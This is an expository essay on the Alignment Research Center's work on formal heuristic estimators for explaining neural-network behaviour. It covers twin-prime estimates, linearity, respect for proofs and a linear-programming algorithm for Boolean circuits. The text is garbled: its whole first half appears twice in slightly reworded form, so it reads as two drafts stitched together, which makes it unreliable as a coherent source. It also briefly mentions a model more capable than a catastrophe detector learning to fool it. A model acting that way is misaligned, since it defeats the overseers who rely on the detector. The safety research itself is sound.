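# What a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour must satisfy, beyond linearity and respect for proofs

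## What is being judged: a quantity, an argument and an estimator

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody can read off from the weights why the program works. Researchers can run the network on many inputs and record what happens, look inside it for parts that match ideas a person would recognise (the field of interpretability), or try to prove theorems about it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intent, wants a kind of explanation between these approaches. It would be a formal object, like a proof, but would give a best estimate rather than a guarantee.

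The programme began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Number theorists routinely use informal but surprisingly reliable arguments to estimate things they cannot prove, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether such arguments could have exact rules, as proofs do. They listed properties that an estimating procedure ought to have, but knew of no procedure with all of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further property and left the search for a procedure open. ARC wants to replace the vague notion of an "explanation" of a neural network's behaviour with these formal arguments. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes formalising them as the first of three hard steps towards detecting when a model misleads its users.

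### From a question to a number

To make the question "Why does this network do well?" precise enough for an algorithm to take as input, we express performance as a number. We fix the network M with its weights, a distribution D of inputs, and a loss function L that gives good outputs low scores. The question then becomes why the average of L(x, M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D is small.

ARC makes this concrete in the blog post that accompanied the 2024 paper. An estimator without information about M's structure should treat M like a network with random weights, which would have high loss. A set of arguments explains M's success if adding those arguments lowers the estimate to M's actual low loss.

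The other quantity is the probability of a rare harmful output. Suppose a second program C inspects M's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over D is then the probability of catastrophe. If one input in a billion triggers the harmful behaviour, a test on a million random inputs will almost certainly miss it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work with ARC researchers, is about estimating probabilities this small. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests using a group of language models as C, with each output investigated at length. Such a detector will make mistakes, and a model more capable than the detector may learn to fool it, so even a perfect estimate of the average gives only how often C returns 1, which may differ from how often catastrophes occur.

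The input distribution is also a problem, because the theory is best suited to distributions with a formula, such as uniformly random bits. For a deployed chatbot, the relevant distribution is whatever people will type, and developers know it only through examples. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview from 2026, accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, so facts about the world have to come from samples, while the analysis of the network itself stays deductive. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies simple layered networks with random weights, still lists such empirical distributions among its open problems.

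Y stands for an expression that specifies a number, and two expressions for the same number may get different estimates. An estimator should return 2 for the constant 2, but the 2024 paper does not require it to return 4 for the expression 2 · 2. Even this multiplication takes some work, and the estimate is only meant to reflect work that the arguments contain.

### Twenty digits

An argument, written π, is a formal object that contains facts or computations relevant to Y. An estimator, written G for "guesser", takes Y and a set Π of arguments and returns a number, G(Y | Π). The estimator has to be an efficient algorithm, since otherwise it could compute Y directly and ignore the arguments. It does not search for arguments itself, so its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given.

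ARC's standard example comes from arithmetic rather than neural networks. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of the roots, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9, and therefore 90 for the sum. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, π₁₀₂ a proof of the sixth digit of √102, and so on. Each argument replaces one 4.5 with a known digit.

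| Digits shown so far | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 5, 4 | 9 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 10 + 17 × 4.5 | 86.5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 9 | 19 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| all twenty | exact sum | 78 |

Strictly, even the initial estimate of 90 needs a short argument that there are twenty terms and that each should be estimated as 4.5. An argument may also narrow down a digit without determining it. Suppose it shows that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth digit is then 5, 6, 7 or 8 (the paper says "seventh" here, apparently a slip), so its average rises to 6.5 and the estimate of Y rises to 92.

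The estimate eventually reaches 78, but after four correct arguments it is 91, further from the truth than where it started. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2022 that no estimator can guarantee that each valid argument improves the estimate, because a true fact about one part may move the estimate away from the total. The initial error of 12 is ordinary chance, since the sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 12.8.

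### The presumption of independence

The digits are an easy case because Y is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related. Products are harder, and so is estimating how often A and B both happen, because the answer depends on how the factors or events are related, which usually nobody knows. Under the presumption of independence, one multiplies the probabilities of A and B, and revises the estimate if someone later shows a connection. For numerical quantities, one assumes by default that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the rule is new, since the mathematician Terence Tao had stated it in much the same form in 2012. They asked how to build it into a general algorithm.

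Twin primes, which are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime, such as 11 and 13, illustrate the presumption of independence. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that whether x is prime tells us nothing about whether x + 2 is, the probability that both are prime is about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N twin pairs up to N. That count grows without limit as N increases, so if we also presume independence across different values of x, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. The claim that there are infinitely many is the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved.

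The count needs a correction because x and x + 2 are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Multiples of 3 reduce the count. Under independence, a fraction (2/3)² = 4/9 of pairs would contain no multiple of 3. But x and x + 2 are never both multiples of 3, so the multiples are spread over more pairs and the true fraction is 1/3, which gives a correction factor of 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. As each prime's factor is included, the total correction goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and it converges to about 1.32. The improved count is 2C₂N/ln²N, where C₂ is about 0.660, roughly 30% above the first guess. The available numerical data fit it.

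Christiano and colleagues separate two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the first method predicts about one twin pair, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The second, which they call defeasibility, is that someone may notice a relation that changes the estimate. For pairs x and x + 1, the same reasoning again predicts N/ln²N prime pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 covered only the uncertainty from chance and made no allowance for a missed relation.

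That example is very easy, because everyone spots the even number. Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ better shows how estimates are revised in practice. For fourth powers, the default estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4%, and two further corrections raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, although there are none. A search up to a million finds no solutions, an outcome with an estimated probability of about 5%. The reason is an algebraic identity that builds large solutions from small ones. A closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise this way, so without a small solution to start from there are none, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

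One indication of how often the presumption holds comes from Christiano and colleagues, who went through a random sample of the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia listed. They judged that they could find a supporting argument of this type that convinced them for more than 75% of the sample. They rightly warn against taking the figure seriously, because they invented the programme and nobody yet knows the answers to the problems.

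Outside mathematics the same rule can be dangerous. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, a number that no feasible amount of testing could establish. If someone only presumes independence and the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The default therefore underestimates the risk when the conditions for harmful behaviour share a common cause, and only a further argument can correct the estimate.

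### What an estimator is like, and where the likeness ends

ARC explains estimators by three comparisons, none of them exact. The closest is with a proof verifier, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Both programs rely on reasoning supplied by others, and both need a formal language for it to be written in. An estimator is meant to include a verifier as a special case, since a proof that Y lies between two bounds should keep the estimate between them. But an estimator must always return a number, whereas a verifier can give no answer until it receives a proof. An estimator must also accept a set of arguments, because one may be a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it, whereas a single valid proof settles a statement for good. Finally, a verifier is correct if it accepts all valid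 proofs and nothing else. No corresponding standard exists yet for estimators, which is why there is a literature on what to require of them.

G(Y | Π) resembles the conditional expectation E[X | A], which is the average of X over the outcomes in which A happened, with computations in place of the event. But Y has no outcomes to average over. The sixth digit of √101, for example, has to be 5. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so it would give 78 for the sum before anyone did any arithmetic. The laws of expectation therefore don't hold for G automatically. Researchers have to impose them as requirements and then find an algorithm that obeys them. The 2022 paper wrote the estimator as an E with a tilde, but Christiano and colleagues switched to G in 2024 so that readers would stop mistaking it for an expected value.

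ARC prefers to treat an estimate as subjective, meaning the best guess of an observer who knows certain facts. Suppose somebody picks a coin's probability of heads, p, at random between 0 and 1, then tosses the coin once. An observer who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of 1/2, one who knows p gives it p, and one who saw the toss gives it 0 or 1. Each answer is correct given what that observer knows. In the same way, 90, 90.5 and 78 are all proper estimates of the same sum, based on different knowledge.

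This picture works well for the digits but badly for the neighbouring primes. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, one who updates beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, can never recover from assigning probability 1 to something false. The estimator is supposed to recover, dropping from 1 to 0 when it is given the remark about even numbers. Christiano and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that the estimates need not be calibrated, so things given a 70% probability need not come true 70% of the time. A human observer also learns from patterns. Someone who saw ten sixth digits in a row come out as 9 would begin to expect more 9s, whereas the estimator that ARC has in mind would keep 4.5 for each remaining digit until an argument gave a reason for the run. Ignoring such patterns is deliberate, and whether it is a virtue depends on how the estimates compare with plain sampling.

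### Three uses of "linear"

The word "linear" turns up in three unrelated senses in this subject.

ARC's linearity requirement is that estimates should add up. If X is a network's average loss on English text and Y its average loss on computer code, the estimate for a mixture of 70% text and 30% code should be 0.7 times the estimate of X plus 0.3 times the estimate of Y. This restricts only the estimator. X and Y are just numbers, and the computation behind them can be as complicated as you like.

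A network would be linear if its output for a weighted sum of inputs were the same weighted sum of its outputs. Useful networks are far from linear because they contain units whose response bends or switches off. The linearity of an estimator therefore does not justify treating the network's output on the average input as its average output. For example, if an input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the network squares it, the average input is 0, which the network maps to 0, but the average output is 1. An estimator can report the correct value of 1 and still be linear in ARC's sense.

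The linear representation hypothesis is a conjecture that trained networks store a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of their internal activations, the values that a network's units take while it runs. Many interpretability methods rely on it, and ARC's 2024 post cites it as an example of the strong assumptions behind current techniques. ARC's own linearity requirement doesn't depend on the hypothesis or provide evidence for it. A network might store its concepts along curves, or in no form that anyone would call a concept, and the estimates of its loss on text and code should still add up.

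### Why the arguments need be neither readable nor certain

Most interpretability research looks for descriptions that people can follow. ARC deliberately gave up this goal. In *Competing with sampling*, it expects trained networks to contain mathematical structure far too complex for people to understand fully, and it allows an explanation to be as large and as unreadable as the network. A "short" explanation in this literature is about the size of the model. The estimator takes this explanation as input and returns a number that people can read.

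There is a practical reason to give up certainty and a philosophical one. The practical reason is that proving tight bounds on interesting behaviour seems infeasible for large networks. Such proofs are possible for small ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from a project in which researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a simple algorithmic task and constructed several formal proofs about it. ARC does not expect this approach to extend to the models people worry about.

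The philosophical motive is in an appendix to the 2022 paper and seems to me the more interesting of the two.

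## What is being judged: a quantity, an argument and an estimator

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. No one writes the finished program by hand or can tell from the weights why it works. Researchers can run the network on many inputs and record what happens, look inside it for parts that match ideas a person would recognise (the field of interpretability), or try to prove theorems about it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intent, wants an explanation that is a formal object, like a proof, but gives a best estimate rather than a guarantee.

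Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) began the programme with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Number theorists routinely use informal but often reliable arguments to estimate things they cannot prove, and the paper explores whether such arguments could have exact rules, as proofs do. It lists properties that an estimating procedure should have, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no procedure with all of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further property and left the search open. ARC wants to use these formal arguments in place of the vague notion of an "explanation" of a neural network's behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists formalising them as the first of three hard steps towards eliciting a model's knowledge.

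### From a question to a number

Before an algorithm can take the question "Why does this network do well?" as input, we have to express it in terms of a quantity. We fix the network M with its weights, a distribution D of inputs, and a loss function L that gives good outputs low scores. The question is then why the average of L(x, M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D is small.

In the blog post that accompanied the 2024 paper, ARC applies this to a network M with low loss. An estimator with no information about M's structure should treat M like a network with random weights, and so estimate a high loss. A set of arguments explains M's success if giving it to the estimator lowers the estimate to M's actual loss.

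The other quantity that matters here is the probability of a rare harmful output. If a second program C inspects M's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average of C(M(x)) over D is the probability of catastrophe. When only one input in a billion triggers the harmful behaviour, a test on a million random inputs will almost certainly miss it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work with ARC researchers, is about probabilities of this kind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests using a group of language models as C, which would investigate each output carefully. Such a detector will make mistakes, and a model cleverer than the detector may learn to fool it, so even a perfect estimate of the average would give only how often C reports a catastrophe.

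The input distribution also causes difficulty, because the theory works best with distributions that have a formula, such as uniformly random bits. For a deployed chatbot, the distribution is whatever people will type, which developers know only through examples. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview from 2026, accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help. Such facts about the world have to come from samples, while the analysis of the network itself stays deductive. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies simple layered networks with random weights, lists handling distributions known only through samples as an open problem.

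Y stands for an expression rather than its value, so two expressions with the same value may get different estimates. An estimator should return 2 for the constant 2, but in the 2024 paper Christiano and colleagues do not require it to return 4 for the expression 2 · 2. Even this multiplication is a computation, and the estimate should reflect only computation that the arguments contain.

### Twenty digits

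An argument, written π, is a formal object that contains facts or computations relevant to Y. An estimator, written G for "guesser", takes Y and a set Π of arguments and returns a number, G(Y | Π). G must be an efficient algorithm, since otherwise it could compute Y without using the arguments. G does not generate arguments, so the estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments supplied to it.

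ARC's standard example uses square roots rather than a neural network. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of the roots, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9, and 90 for the sum. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, π₁₀₂ the corresponding proof for √102, and so on. Each argument replaces one 4.5 in the estimate with a known digit.

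| Digits shown so far | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| 5, 4 | 9 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 10 + 17 × 4.5 | 86.5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 9 | 19 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| all twenty | exact sum | 78 |

Strictly, even the initial estimate of 90 needs a short argument that there are twenty terms and that each should be estimated as 4.5. An argument may also determine a digit only partly. For example, if it shows that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the sixth digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. (The paper has "seventh" here, apparently by mistake.) The digit's average then rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and the estimate of Y rises to 92.

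After four correct arguments the estimate is 91, further from the true total of 78 than where it started. Christiano and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that no estimator can guarantee that every valid argument improves the estimate, because a true fact about one part may happen to move the estimate away from the total. The initial error of 12 is also unsurprising, since the sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 12.8.

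### The presumption of independence

The digits are an easy case because Y is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related. Products are harder, and so is estimating how often A and B both happen, because the answer depends on how A and B are related, which is usually unknown. The presumption of independence is the rule of multiplying the two probabilities in that situation, and revising the estimate if someone later shows a connection. For numerical quantities, the rule is to assume that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues don't claim the rule is new, and the mathematician Terence Tao had stated it in much the same form in 2012. They asked how to build it into a general algorithm.

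Twin primes, which are pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime, such as 11 and 13, illustrate the presumption of independence. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that the primality of x and the primality of x + 2 are independent, then both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N twin pairs up to N. That count grows without limit, so if we also presume independence across different values of x, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. This is the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved.

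The count needs a correction because the chances that x and x + 2 are prime are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Multiples of 3 reduce the count. Under independence, (2/3)² = 4/9 of pairs would contain no multiple of 3. But x and x + 2 are never both multiples of 3, so the multiples spread over more pairs and the true fraction is 1/3, lower by a factor of 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying these factors in turn gives corrections of 2, 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, which settle near 1.32 as more primes are included. The improved count, 2C₂N/ln²N with C₂ about 0.660, is roughly 30% above the first guess and appears to fit the numerical data.

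Christiano and his co-authors separate two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the first method predicts about one twin pair, so finding none or three would not be surprising. The second, which they call defeasibility, is that someone may notice a relation that changes the estimate altogether. Applied to pairs x and x + 1, the same reasoning again predicts N/ln²N prime pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of having missed a relation like this.

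That example is very easy, because everyone spots the even number. Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is a better test of how revision goes in practice. For fourth powers, the default estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4%, and two further corrections raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, but there are none. A search up to a million finds nothing, an outcome the method had given a probability of about 5%. The estimate had left out an algebraic identity that builds large solutions from small ones. A closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise in this way, so without a small solution to start from there are none, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

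One estimate of how often the presumption holds up comes from Christiano and colleagues, who sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They judged that for more than 75% they could find a supporting argument of this type that convinced them. They rightly warn against taking the figure too seriously. It counts arguments that persuaded the people who started the programme, about problems that are still unsolved.

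Presuming independence by default can be dangerous outside mathematics. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, a number that no feasible amount of testing could establish. If someone merely presumes independence and the conditions in fact always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. When the conditions for harmful behaviour have a common cause, the default underestimates the risk, and only a further argument can correct it.

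### What an estimator is like, and where the likeness ends

ARC explains estimators by three imperfect comparisons. The closest is with a proof verifier, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Both programs rely on reasoning that others supply in a formal language. An estimator should even include a verifier as a special case, since a proof that Y lies between two bounds should keep the estimate between them. But a verifier can leave a statement undecided until it receives a proof, and one valid proof is then conclusive. An estimator must always return a number, and it must accept a whole set of arguments, because one may give a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it. Logicians also agree that a verifier should be sound and complete, whereas estimators have no agreed standard yet, which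 is why there is a literature on what to require of them.

G(Y | Π) resembles a conditional expectation E[X | A], with computations in place of an event. But E[X | A] is the average of X over the outcomes in which A happened, and Y has no outcomes to average over. The sixth digit of √101 is 5 and could not have been anything else. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so it would return 78 for the sum before anyone did any arithmetic. The familiar laws of expectation therefore do not automatically hold for G. Someone has to impose them as requirements and then find an algorithm that obeys them. The 2022 paper wrote the estimator as an E with a tilde, and in 2024 Christiano and colleagues switched to G to stress that it is not an expected value.

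ARC prefers to think in terms of a subjective estimate, which is the best guess of an observer who knows certain facts. Suppose somebody draws a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it. An observer who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of 1/2, one who also knows p gives it p, and one who saw the toss gives it 0 or 1. None of them is mistaken. In the same way, 90, 90.5 and 78 are all proper estimates of the same sum, made from different states of knowledge.

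This picture works well for the digits but badly for the neighbouring primes. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, one who updates beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, can never recover from assigning probability 1 to something false. The estimator has to recover, dropping from 1 to 0 when it is given the remark about even numbers. Christiano and colleagues accept in the 2022 paper that the estimates need not be calibrated, meaning that the things to which the estimator gives 70% need not come true 70% of the time. A person who saw ten sixth digits in a row come out as 9 would begin to expect more 9s, but the estimator that ARC has in mind would keep 4.5 for each remaining digit until it was given an argument that explained the run. ARC intends this, and whether it is an advantage depends on how the estimates compare with plain sampling.

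### Three uses of "linear"

By linearity, ARC means that the estimate of a weighted sum should equal the same weighted sum of the individual estimates. If X is a network's average loss on English text and Y is its average loss on computer code, the estimate for a mixture of 70% text and 30% code should be 0.7 times the estimate of X plus 0.3 times the estimate of Y. This restricts only the estimator, because X and Y are numbers, however complicated the computation that produces them.

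A network is linear if its output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of its outputs for those inputs. Useful networks are far from linear because they contain units whose response curves or drops to zero. An estimator's linearity therefore does not justify running the average input through the network to get the average output. If a network squares an input that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input is 0, which the network maps to 0, but the average output is 1. An estimator can return the correct value of 1 and still be linear in ARC's sense.

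The linear representation hypothesis is a conjecture that trained networks store a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of their internal activations, the values that a network's units take while it runs. ARC's 2024 post cites it as an example of the strong assumptions on which current interpretability techniques tend to depend. ARC's own requirement does not depend on the hypothesis or support it. Even if a network stored its concepts along curves, or in no form that anyone would call a concept, the estimates of its loss on text and code should still add up.

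### Why the arguments need be neither readable nor certain

Most interpretability research looks for descriptions that people can follow, a goal ARC deliberately gave up. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects trained networks to contain mathematical structure far too complex for people to understand fully, and it allows an explanation to be as large and unreadable as the network. In this literature, a "short" explanation is one about the size of the model. The estimator processes the argument and gives people a number.

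There is a practical reason to give up certainty and a philosophical one. The practical reason is that proofs of tight bounds on interesting behaviour look out of reach for large networks. They are possible for small ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes work in which researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on an algorithmic task and then constructed several formal proofs of its performance. ARC does not expect this approach to extend to the models people worry about.

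An appendix to the 2022 paper gives the philosophical motive. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. This is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, but it does not show why. Christiano and colleagues grant that the test is more convincing than a heuristic argument, which could overlook a relevant consideration. But the test would work equally well on a version of the circuit cryptographically scrambled to hide its structure, whereas an efficient proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would require undoing the scrambling. A proof also shows which changes to the circuit would leave the result intact. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a proof explains by exposing structure and that its certainty is a separate benefit, so an argument without certainty might explain just as well. They admit that they cannot define the distinction formally. Proofs that only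 check every possible input give their conclusion some support, because they are as certain as any other proof but explain no more than a table of results.

Someone who receives a proof does not need to understand it or trust its author, because a sound verifier will reject a bad one. An argument that is both unreadable and uncertain comes with no such guarantee, so its reader has to rely entirely on the estimator.

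Suitable arguments might exist without anyone being able to find them. In *returning to arc*, ARC's returning executive director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one for a trained network is not much harder than training the network. Nobody can yet derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, although anyone can measure the rate.

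## Checking that estimates add up and agree with proofs

The easiest checks on an estimator compare its estimates with one another and with proven facts. These checks don't require knowing the true value of Y. Christiano and colleagues formalized three such requirements in 2022.

### Constants, sums and proofs

An estimator must return a constant unchanged, so G(c | Π) = c for every number c and every set of arguments Π. Linearity requires that for all quantities X and Y and all numbers a and b,

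G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π).

The equation applies only when both sides use the same arguments Π, so an estimate of X + Y made with ten arguments may differ from the sum of the estimates of X and Y made with three.

An estimator G respects proofs if any proof that a quantity X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π. Further arguments therefore cannot pull the estimate below 0. What counts as a proof depends on the proof system, and the 2022 paper calls for an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible.

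The definition covers only a lower bound of 0, but together with the other two requirements it extends to any bound. Suppose somebody proves that Y ≤ 10. Then 10 − Y ≥ 0, so G(10 − Y | Π) ≥ 0. By linearity, the left side equals G(10 | Π) − G(Y | Π). The first term is 10 because 10 is a constant, so G(Y | Π) ≤ 10.

Equalities follow in the same way. A proof that X = Y gives two inequalities, X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. Linearity turns the first into G(X | Π) ≥ G(Y | Π) and the second into G(Y | Π) ≥ G(X | Π), so the two estimates must be equal. This applies only once Π includes the proof.

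The expression 2 · 2 is the simplest case. A one-line proof that 2 · 2 = 4 would make its estimate equal that of the constant 4. Christiano and colleagues held in 2024 that without such a proof the estimate need not be 4. This makes sense only if the dot multiplies two expressions, because linearity covers only multiplication by a fixed coefficient. If the first 2 were a coefficient, linearity with a = 2 and X = 2 would give 2 · G(2 | Π) = 4 without the proof. Requiring a proof for such simple arithmetic still looks pedantic, but there is a good reason for it, which is easier to see with the logic circuits below.

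### Four halves that make two

The 2022 paper includes an estimator that fails, although its rule seems fair. Each argument is a proof that X lies between two numbers. The estimator takes the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound, and returns their midpoint. If there are no bounds, it returns 0.

Let A and B be bits whose definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either bit or any relation between them. The product AB is 1 if both bits are 1, and otherwise 0. We can prove only that it lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2. The same is true of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0, so they always sum to 1. Multiplying out the brackets proves this, and given that proof the estimator returns 1 when applied to the sum itself.

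Ten such bits have 1,024 combinations, and the estimates for them add up to 512. For the chance that ten obscure conditions inside a network all hold, this estimator would give 1/2, when a sensible guess would be about one in a thousand.

Checking respect for proofs does not reveal the mistake, because every estimate lies within its proven bounds. (Strictly, the estimator also fails on constants, since without arguments it returns 0 even for the constant 5, but a special rule would fix that.) Checking linearity does reveal the mistake, but linearity doesn't determine the right estimates. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each combination, and these estimates add up to 1, but estimates of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would also add up to 1.

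A method's estimates can also add up but disagree with proofs. An appendix to the 2022 paper describes such a method, which follows averages and correlations through a calculation. It often returns a negative number for the average of a square, which is provably at least 0. Replacing such estimates with 0 restores respect for proofs but breaks linearity. Suppose X and Y are both provably non-negative, and the method returns −1 for X, 3 for Y and therefore 2 for X + Y. After the repair, the estimates for X and Y are 0 and 3, but the estimate for their sum is still 2. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the repair because it discards whatever went into the original estimate and substitutes the lowest possible value.

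### Meeting both requirements for circuits

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives an efficient algorithm that meets both requirements in a restricted setting. The relevant chapter, which comes from work at ARC, deals with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit C is an arrangement of logic gates that takes n bits and outputs one bit. The algorithm estimates the circuit's acceptance probability p(C), the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which it outputs 1.

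Write C[x₁ = 0] for the circuit with its first input fixed at 0. Half of all inputs have x₁ = 0, so p(C) is the average of p(C[x₁ = 0]) and p(C[x₁ = 1]). Neyman's version of linearity requires the estimates to obey the same rule, for the first input and for every other:

G(C | Π) = ½ (G(C[xᵢ = 0] | Π) + G(C[xᵢ = 1] | Π)).

Fixing all n input bits, one at a time, shows that the estimate for C must equal the average of the estimates for all 2ⁿ individual inputs.

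The reason for leaving 2 · 2 alone is that an efficient linear estimator has to leave some easy calculations undone until an argument contains them. Running a circuit on one input is easy. But if an estimator returned the true output whenever the question concerned a single input, linearity would force its estimate for the whole circuit to be the exact acceptance probability, even with no arguments. Computing that probability amounts to counting the inputs that the circuit accepts, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for every circuit.

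Neyman's version of respect for proofs covers linear constraints on several circuits at once. If somebody proves that a₁p(C₁) + … + aₖp(Cₖ) ≤ b, the estimates must satisfy the same inequality. This requirement should not extend to every provable statement. For example, if a proof shows that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, averaging the possible values can reasonably give an estimate of 1/2, although p(C) itself cannot be 1/2. Linear constraints avoid this problem because if all the candidates for the true values satisfy a linear constraint, so does their average.

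The requirement to respect proofs is meant to ensure that the language of arguments is expressive enough, and it has the advantage that we can state it exactly. It serves this purpose even though hardly anyone can prove anything useful about a large network. Neyman expects arguments about a trained network to come from a training process that runs alongside the network's own, and he expects few of them to be proofs. In practice, I expect trivial proofs to matter most, such as that a squared error is never negative or that a probability never exceeds 1.

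### The algorithm on a two-input AND

Let C be the circuit x₁ AND x₂, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so p(C) = 1/4. One argument proves that p(C[x₁ = 0]) = 0, because AND outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. The others prove only that p(C) and p(C[x₁ = 1]) lie between 0 and 1, which is true of any circuit. None of the arguments includes the fact that p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 1/2, although it is easy to see.

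The algorithm first checks the proofs and lists the linear constraints they establish. It then adds equations that must hold between different versions of the same circuit. Nobody has to supply these equations as arguments. Here it adds p(C) = ½p(C[x₁ = 0]) + ½p(C[x₁ = 1]).

The next step is linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The estimate for C[x₁ = 0] must be 0. The estimate for C[x₁ = 1] can be any number t from 0 to 1, and the estimate for C is then t/2. The solver returns one of these solutions.

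The last step must handle questions about versions of the circuit that are not on the list, such as C[x₂ = 1]. The algorithm builds a simple model of the circuit's output on each input. It gives each listed version of the circuit a coefficient, and the modelled output on an input is the sum of the coefficients of the versions consistent with that input. The coefficients must reproduce the solver's estimates. If several sets of coefficients do, the algorithm uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the AND circuit, the model outputs 0 when x₁ = 0 and t when x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. Every answer is an average of this one model's outputs, so the answers add up. The answer for C is (0 + 0 + t + t)/4, or t/2.

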